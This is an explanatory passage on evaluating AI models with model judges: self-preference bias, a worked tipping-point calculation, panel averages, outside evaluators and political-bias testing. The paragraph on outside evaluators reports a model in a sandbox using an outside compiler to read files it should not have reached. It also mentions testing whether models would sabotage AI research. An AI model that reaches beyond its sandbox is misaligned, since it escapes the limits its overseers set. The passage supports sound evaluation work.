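Some companies deliberately choose a competing model as the judge. The software company SealMetrics had a Qwen model score a comparison in which the same model was the eventual winner's strongest competitor. SealMetrics argued that any self-preference would work against the result it hoped for. This is a good design for defending a win, because self-preference is unlikely to explain why a model beat the judge itself.

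A loss under a competitor's judge is much weaker evidence than a win, because the judge's preference for its own answers could have caused the loss. The design also fails if the judge undervalues its own answers, because it then helps the model it was supposed to handicap.

Using both companies' judges is better than using either alone, because a win with both doesn't depend only on the judge from the winner's provider. If each judge prefers its own provider's candidate, the researcher still needs an outside judge.

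### The tipping-point test

A simple calculation shows whether a lead is large enough to survive a judge's preference. The tipping point is the amount of favour that would reduce the lead to zero. In the invented table used earlier, judge P comes from candidate A's provider and puts A 10 points ahead of B. The tipping point is therefore 10. The measured favour was 6 points:

lead with the own judge − measured favour = 10 − 6 = 4 points

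A still leads after the correction, by the same 4 points that the outside judge R found. If P had put A only 5 points ahead, correcting for the same bias would have put A behind.

The lead of 10 points and the favour of 6 are both estimates, so the corrected lead of 4 needs an interval. Suppose the standard errors are 1.5 points for the lead and 2 for the favour, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the corrected lead is then √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is 4 ± 4.9. The interval includes zero, so the order is undecided. In practice both estimates usually come from the same items, so their errors may not be independent. The researcher should therefore resample the items and recalculate the corrected lead each time.

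On a panel, a judge's favour for its own provider's model affects the average score only in proportion to that judge's share of the average. In FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.6 points on the average of three judges. Google's judge could account for that lead alone if it had favoured its own model by 1.8 points. The estimates for individual judges give less reason to suspect this than the average favour of 3.23% does, because Anthropic's judge was the one that clearly favoured its own answers. GPT-4o, the outside judge, put Gemini 1.5 Pro 2.2 points ahead, but that is within the margin of error, so it remains unclear which model ranks higher.

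Even if nobody has measured how much the judge favours its own provider's models, the tipping point is worth reporting because it shows how strong that preference would have to be to change the conclusion. The test covers only the judge's preference. To assess Claude's lead over GPT-5 in even-handedness, a reader would also need a tipping point for the effect of the system prompt.

### What outside evaluators add

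Outside evaluators can bring in test cases that the provider didn't think of. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, but one partner set up an environment in which the model worked inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, and could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Both the partner and Anthropic considered the incident minor, but the new environment revealed behavior that re-scoring Anthropic's own transcripts would have missed.

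Outsiders can also test which political opinions a model expresses. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* had four models rate political statements on a seven-point scale and score each other's responses, and found all of them left of centre. These results don't contradict Anthropic's high scores for even-handedness, because a model can give left-leaning answers to a quiz and still write equally good essays for both parties. But a buyer who saw only the even-handedness score might not realise that it doesn't measure the model's opinions. Quizzes are also limited because, as OpenAI points out, they cover only a small part of what people use chatbots for.

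An evaluator can be independent of the provider and still not be neutral. Governments buy AI systems and can write the standards for them, but they also have political interests. Axios noted that the definition of bias in Trump's executive order pointed to support for the government's own position on contentious issues. Outside evaluators also often depend on providers for early access to models, and confidentiality agreements can delay or prevent publication. The two observations missing from Anthropic's system card came from outside partners, and readers still don't know what those observations were.

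Some outsiders take over only part of the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses Petri, a tool whose first scenarios and rubric came from Anthropic, to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute runs the tests and interprets the results itself. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody also checks the parts inherited from Anthropic.

An outside group could now use the published materials to do most of the work still needed to test the claim that Claude is more even-handed than GPT-5. It would run both models without system prompts and use judge models from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also ask supporters of each party whether the answers had made their side's case well, which is close to a standard that Anthropic sets for Claude. It would commit in advance to publishing the result, whichever model did better.
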